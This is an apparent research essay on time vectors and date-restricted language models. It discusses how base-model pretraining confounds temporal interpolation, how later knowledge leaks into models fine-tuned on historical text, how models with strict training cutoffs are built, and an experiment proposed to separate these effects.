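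More bases of this kind are becoming available. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses "point-in-time" models, which share an architecture and training recipe but learn from web snapshots of different years. Making the same time vectors on each model could show how the results change with the base. The useful base for testing interpolation to 2014 is one whose snapshot ends before 2014, even if it also contains much older text.

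### Does it matter where a gain comes from?

Someone who has T5 and labelled tweets from 2015 and 2020, and who needs to classify tweets from 2017, could reasonably argue that it doesn't matter why averaging helps. If averaging the models fine-tuned on each year works better than using either alone, it is useful whether the knowledge came from C4 or from the tweets. Using what a base model already knows is one of the main reasons to fine-tune it.

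This reply defends the claims about performance. Averaging the end-year models improved T5 on the years between them without further training, and the confound doesn't change those scores. The evidence for temporal misalignment in fine-tuning also holds. Two models fine-tuned from the same base on different years perform differently on 2014 text, and the base alone can't explain that difference.

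The reply does not support claims about what the vectors contain. If T5 had already learned about 2014, good results for that year don't show that mixing the 2012 and 2016 vectors adds knowledge of 2014 that the model lacked. They also don't show that the direction from one year to another would work on a base model with different pretraining data.

It also fails for the practical claim that the method will work on years after the base model's cutoff. People who want to keep a model current care most about those years, and pretraining can't help there. In the time-vector experiments, 2020 is the only test year that falls entirely after C4 was collected. Time analogies improved the two larger T5 models on tweets from 2020, while T5-large got worse on tweets from 2016 and 2017, which C4 could cover. If the gains came mainly from pretraining, we would expect the opposite. But the analogy for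 2020 used unlabelled tweets from that year, so the result isn't evidence that a model can adapt to a new year without any text from it.

A historian who wants a model of 2014, or an economist who wants to test forecasts on past data, needs a model with no information about later events. Adding a 2014 vector to T5 doesn't remove what T5 learned in pretraining from text written between 2015 and 2019.

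## What do models trained only on dated text show?

One way to keep later information out of a model is to pretrain it only on text from before the chosen date. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this with fine-tuning a modern model. The researchers divided books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940 and took 10 million tokens from each. For every period, they trained a small model from scratch and fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on the same text.

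The weights of each fine-tuned Llama are also its base model's weights plus a time vector, so any modern knowledge in the fine-tuned model is knowledge that adding the vector did not remove.

### Leakage after fine-tuning

To measure temporal leakage, Fittschen and colleagues used example sentences from the Oxford English Dictionary, which gives the year when each sense of a word first appeared. The model reads a sentence up to the word in question and passes if that word is among its 100 most probable answers. For a model whose training text ends in a given year,

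leakage = share of sentences with later senses that it completes,

recall = share of sentences with earlier senses that it completes,

normalised leakage = leakage / recall.

Normalised leakage is the share of newer-sense sentences a model completes, divided by the share of older-sense sentences it completes. A large model that completes 20% of the newer and 40% of the older would score 0.5, and a small model that completes 5% and 20% would score 0.25. The division roughly corrects for skill, because a better model can guess more new senses from context. For example, one test sentence is about winning three gold medals and a silver, a use of "silver" that the dictionary dates to 1960. Even the scratch models for 1750–1820 ranked "silver" about 13th on average, presumably because gold and silver appear together in texts of any period.

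The fine-tuned models leaked more than the scratch models, and the difference remained after normalising. In one sentence, the police tow a car to a "pound", a sense of the word that dates from 1970. The Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750–1820 ranked "pound" first, while none of the three scratch models for that period had it in their top 100. Someone who had never heard of cars could not infer the word from the rest of the sentence, so the answer almost certainly came from Llama's pretraining.

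Fine-tuning can also hide a change that did happen. Another sentence, from 1837, uses "cholera" for a disease of pigs. The scratch model for 1750–1820 rated the word as plausible, but the one for 1910–1940 did not, since by then it usually meant a particular human disease. All five fine-tuned models ranked it between 11th and 19th, near its rank in the original Llama 3.

The scratch models also matched their periods better. Their perplexity was lowest on text from their own period and rose steadily as the text got earlier or later. Of the fine-tuned models, only those for the earlier periods had much lower perplexity on text from their own period than on other text. But the scratch models did worse on a test of English grammar, scoring 70 to 74%, compared with 81 to 84% for the fine-tuned models of the four later periods.

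The two groups differ in size as well as in pretraining, since Llama 3 has about 23 times as many weights as the scratch models. The BabyLlama-2 models that Fittschen and colleagues fine-tuned help to separate these causes, because BabyLlama-2 has the same design and size as the scratch models but was pretrained on 10 million tokens of general English. These models also leaked more than the scratch models, although they were worse at predicting the historical text. Size therefore can't be the only cause, and even a little undated pretraining seems to increase leakage. The comparison is imperfect because the BabyLlama-2 models had seen more text in total.

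The boundaries between periods are approximate because a language model estimated when each book was published. In a test on about a thousand works, its estimate was within ten years for only 81%. Misdated books could put some text in a neighbouring period, but they are an unlikely source for a phrase from 1970.

### Historical models built on Llama 3

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built historical models on a larger scale to test whether an AI system can follow or predict changes in moral values. The models were meant to stand in for the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st. For each century, they continued pretraining the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights on that century's books, laws and other documents. They then taught the models to answer questions, using examples that GPT-4 had helped select as timeless and morally neutral. From each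 model's answers to several thousand questions, they calculated 19 scores that describe its values.

Using neutral examples limits how many modern values enter in the last stage of training, but Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. When describing their data preparation and training, Qiu and colleagues discuss mislabelled documents and scanning errors, but not modern knowledge or values left over from Llama 3. Some probably remain, because Fittschen and colleagues measured leakage in models also built on Llama 3.

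This could affect the results, because the models are compared by the cosine similarity of their value scores. If the models for all nine centuries retain traces of Llama 3, the centuries will look more alike than they were. The problem is probably worst for the centuries with the least surviving text.

### Models with strict cutoffs

In finance, researchers test trading rules on old news, and a model trained on text about later events can make a rule look better than it is. To avoid this, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two series of small models, ChronoGPT and ChronoBERT, in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. Each series has a model with a cutoff at the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the first model in each series on 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then trained each later model by starting from the previous one and adding another year of text.

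To check for leakage, they asked each ChronoBERT model to name the president who took office after a given election. None named a new president elected after its cutoff. The 2020 model did give Trump for 2024, but he was already president in 2020. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He and colleagues ran a similar test on versions of ChronoGPT that follow instructions. The 26 models gave 67 right answers out of 83 for elections before their cutoffs and 0 out of 73 for later ones. This rules out heavy leakage, but a test with six elections could easily miss a small amount.

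The loss of ability depends on the task. ChronoBERT with a 1999 cutoff averaged 84.7 on GLUE, about the same as Google's original 2018 BERT (84.5) and not far below the much larger Llama 3.1 (86.3). In open-ended instruction following, ChronoGPT won only 13 to 17% of its comparisons with a Qwen chat model of similar size. The Qwen model had trained on about 31 times as many tokens. Much of this gap therefore comes from the shortage of dated text.

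In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text. The researchers sorted the text by when Common Crawl collected it, so the cutoffs are strict, but some text is older than its crawl date. On news headlines about listed companies, the 2020 model's relative perplexity began to rise steadily around its cutoff, and the other models showed the same pattern at theirs.

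DatedGPT performs about as well as other small models. Its instruction-following versions averaged 39.4 to 41.8 on seven general tests, while five undated models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights averaged 36.6 to 41.1. Not all of the undated models were trained to follow instructions, which favours DatedGPT on one of the tests.

The two finance groups disagree about how much later knowledge matters. He and colleagues found that ChronoBERT predicted stock returns about as well as Llama 3.1, and concluded that the bias from later knowledge is modest. Yan and colleagues compared more closely matched models, which had the same design but different cutoffs. For each headline, they took one rating from the previous year's model and another from the 2024 model. The difference between the two ratings helped to predict the next day's return. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with an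 extra return of about 0.26%, which was highly significant. Some of this could reflect a slightly better model rather than hindsight, since the 2024 model also scores higher on general tests, but Yan and colleagues think this unlikely.

### A cutoff of 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*). Nearly all of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used answers made only of words from the old source passages and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Answers written freely by a modern model could have introduced modern language even if they mentioned no modern facts.

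The model was tested on 1,744 historical events. Under a strict standard, which requires the right year and some correct detail, the better of its two instruction-following versions recalled 6.2% of events before the cutoff and 0.1% of later ones, or about one event. Under a looser standard that ignores the year, it recalled 20.3% and 0.6%. A model that recalls little overall can easily show low leakage, so it helps to divide the recall rate for later events by the rate for earlier ones, as Fittschen and colleagues do. Under the looser standard, this gives a normalised leakage of about 0.03.

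Some later text got into the training data. Luo and colleagues found that the model could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals and other series that had started before 1913. The library catalogue dated each series by its first volume, so the filter let later volumes through. Talkie-1930, another historical model, correctly named the US president in 1936.

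Historical models also do worse on general tests, partly because the tests use modern English. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, in the style and setting of an earlier age (accuracy in %):

| Model | Weights (billions) | Latest training text | School science (ARC-Easy) | HellaSwag | HellaSwag, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
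| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 43.3 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 | 1930 | 55.8 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 | 2019 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 2025 | 77.4 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

Rewriting the test narrows the gap between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B from 30 points to 14. On the rewritten version, TypewriterLM does about as well as GPT-2 XL, which has a fifth as many weights.

### Mixing outputs instead of weights

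A model trained on a single period misses everything that earlier periods could teach it. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, address this by combining several dated models. They trained six models with 480 million weights each, one for every two years from 2013 to 2024, and mix their predictions:

P(next token) = Σ w_k P_k(next token),

where P_k is the prediction of the model for period k and the weights w_k sum to 1. For a question about a given year, the sum leaves out every model trained on later text. The weights can be equal, or a small extra network can set them for each input.

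Mixing outputs works even for models trained separately from scratch, because their weights don't need to be compatible. But the user has to run several models at once, as with any ensemble.

The best version of TiMoE, using all six models, averaged 49.6% on eight general tests. A single model of the same size trained on all the text scored 52.5%, so splitting the text by date lowered the score by about three points. On about 10,000 questions whose answers change over time, TiMoE was roughly three points more accurate than general models with about 3 billion weights given the date in the prompt. Faro and colleagues also sorted their text by crawl date, which has the same drawback.

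### Telling a model to ignore what came later

Instructing a modern model to answer as if it had an earlier cutoff takes no training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with three large models in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* It worked for about 82.5% of questions about facts and 70% of questions about word meanings, but for only 19.2% of questions that an event after the cutoff affects indirectly. For example, a model with a cutoff in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Models that reason before answering had success rates between 48 and 72% on such questions.

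In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on a stricter version of the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Prompting can therefore suppress many direct answers, but the knowledge stays in the weights and can still influence a forecast.

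### An experiment that would separate the causes

*Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) also argues that the base model's mixed pretraining text confounds time vectors. It introduces a new series of models pretrained on dated text. This avoids the confound but doesn't show how much the confound contributed to the earlier results.

To find out, one could make the same time vectors on bases with different cutoffs. The DatedGPT base models are suitable because they share a design and a training recipe:

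1. Take the base models with cutoffs in 2013 and 2019.
2. Fine-tune each on the same news from 2014, and separately on the same news from 2018, with several random seeds. Subtract the base each time.
3. On each base, average the two vectors and test the result on news from 2015 to 2017.
4. Record the gain over the better of the two end-year models.

Only the 2019 base could have seen text from the missing years in pretraining. But its gain might also be larger simply because it is a better model or easier to merge, so each base needs its own controls:

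| Control | How to make it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled dates | pool the news from 2014 and 2018, divide it at random into two sets, and average their vectors | the gain from the same text when it isn't separated by year |
| Same-year average | average two vectors from different samples of 2014, and do the same for 2018 | the gain from averaging alone |
| Scaling alone | shrink one year's vector to the length of the two-year average | the gain from staying closer to the base |

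Suppose mixing the two years gains 5 points on the 2019 base and 4 on the 2013 base, while same-year averages gain 2 points on each. Then mixing years adds 3 points over same-year averaging on the 2019 base and 2 on the 2013 base. One of the 3 points seems to depend on pretraining text from 2014 to 2019, and the other two do not.

The coefficients should come from past data. For interpolation, one could choose them on an earlier pair of years, such as 2010 and 2014, and then keep them fixed. The same base models could test time analogies and extrapolation to 2020, which is after both cutoffs. For extrapolation, the rehearsal procedure of Madaan and colleagues would set the coefficients without any data from that year.

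In this experiment, fine-tuning could still give the 2013 base some knowledge of the missing years, because news from 2018 often mentions events from 2015 to 2017. The effect may also be small in models of this size, although Longpre and colleagues found one in models with 1.5 billion weights.

### Why the vectors have to stay on their own base

Each DatedGPT model was trained from scratch, so their hidden units are not in matching order. If the 2014 vector from one base were mixed with the 2018 vector from the other, a change that teaches one model something about 2014 would alter unrelated parts of the other. The experiment should therefore compare how much the edits improve each base, not compare or combine the vectors.

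Several methods try to translate a vector from one base to another. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the first base's units to match the second's and apply the same reordering π to the task vector:

θ_new = θ_B + π(τ_A).

This is harder in transformers because each attention layer has several heads, and an ordinary reordering would mix parts of different heads. Rinaldi and colleagues first match whole heads, using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of units, and then reorder the units within each matched pair. The translated vectors improved the new base on the task without any data or training. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) instead rotates the vectors to fit the new base.

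These translations are approximate, so if a translated time vector failed, it would be unclear whether the dates or the translation caused the failure. ChronoGPT's yearly models avoid part of this problem because each continues training from the previous year's model, which should keep each unit's role similar between neighbouring years. But the models differ in more than their cutoffs, because the later ones have had more training and, from 2013 on, their training text includes Common Crawl.

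### The closest published tests

A brief search in December 2026 found no published experiment that makes the same time vectors on bases with different cutoffs. The closest work is on models that forecast series of numbers, such as electricity demand. *TSFMAudit* (2026) looks for contamination by measuring how efficiently a model adapts to a dataset during fine-tuning. Models also adapt quickly to easy data, so it compares the model with similar ones that never saw the dataset. In the experiment on time vectors, a base with an early cutoff would be the comparison model that never saw the data.

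*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) planted copies of some data in a model's training set and later fine-tuned the model on that data. Fine-tuning on data the model had never seen moved the weights by 0.71% of their length, while fine-tuning on data planted 32 times moved them by only 0.27%. If language models behave the same way, a 2014 time vector should be shorter on a base model already trained on a lot of text from 2014.

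The vectors' lengths would be easy to record, but they may not be sensitive enough. The same test found no such difference in a released forecasting model, which would have seen any one piece of data far less often. Data from its training set moved the weights by 0.74%, and clean data moved them by 0.70%. A clearly shorter vector on the newer base would be evidence of the confound, but vectors of equal length would not rule it out. Yan and colleagues have released all twelve DatedGPT models, so the experiment would require only fine-tuning and testing.
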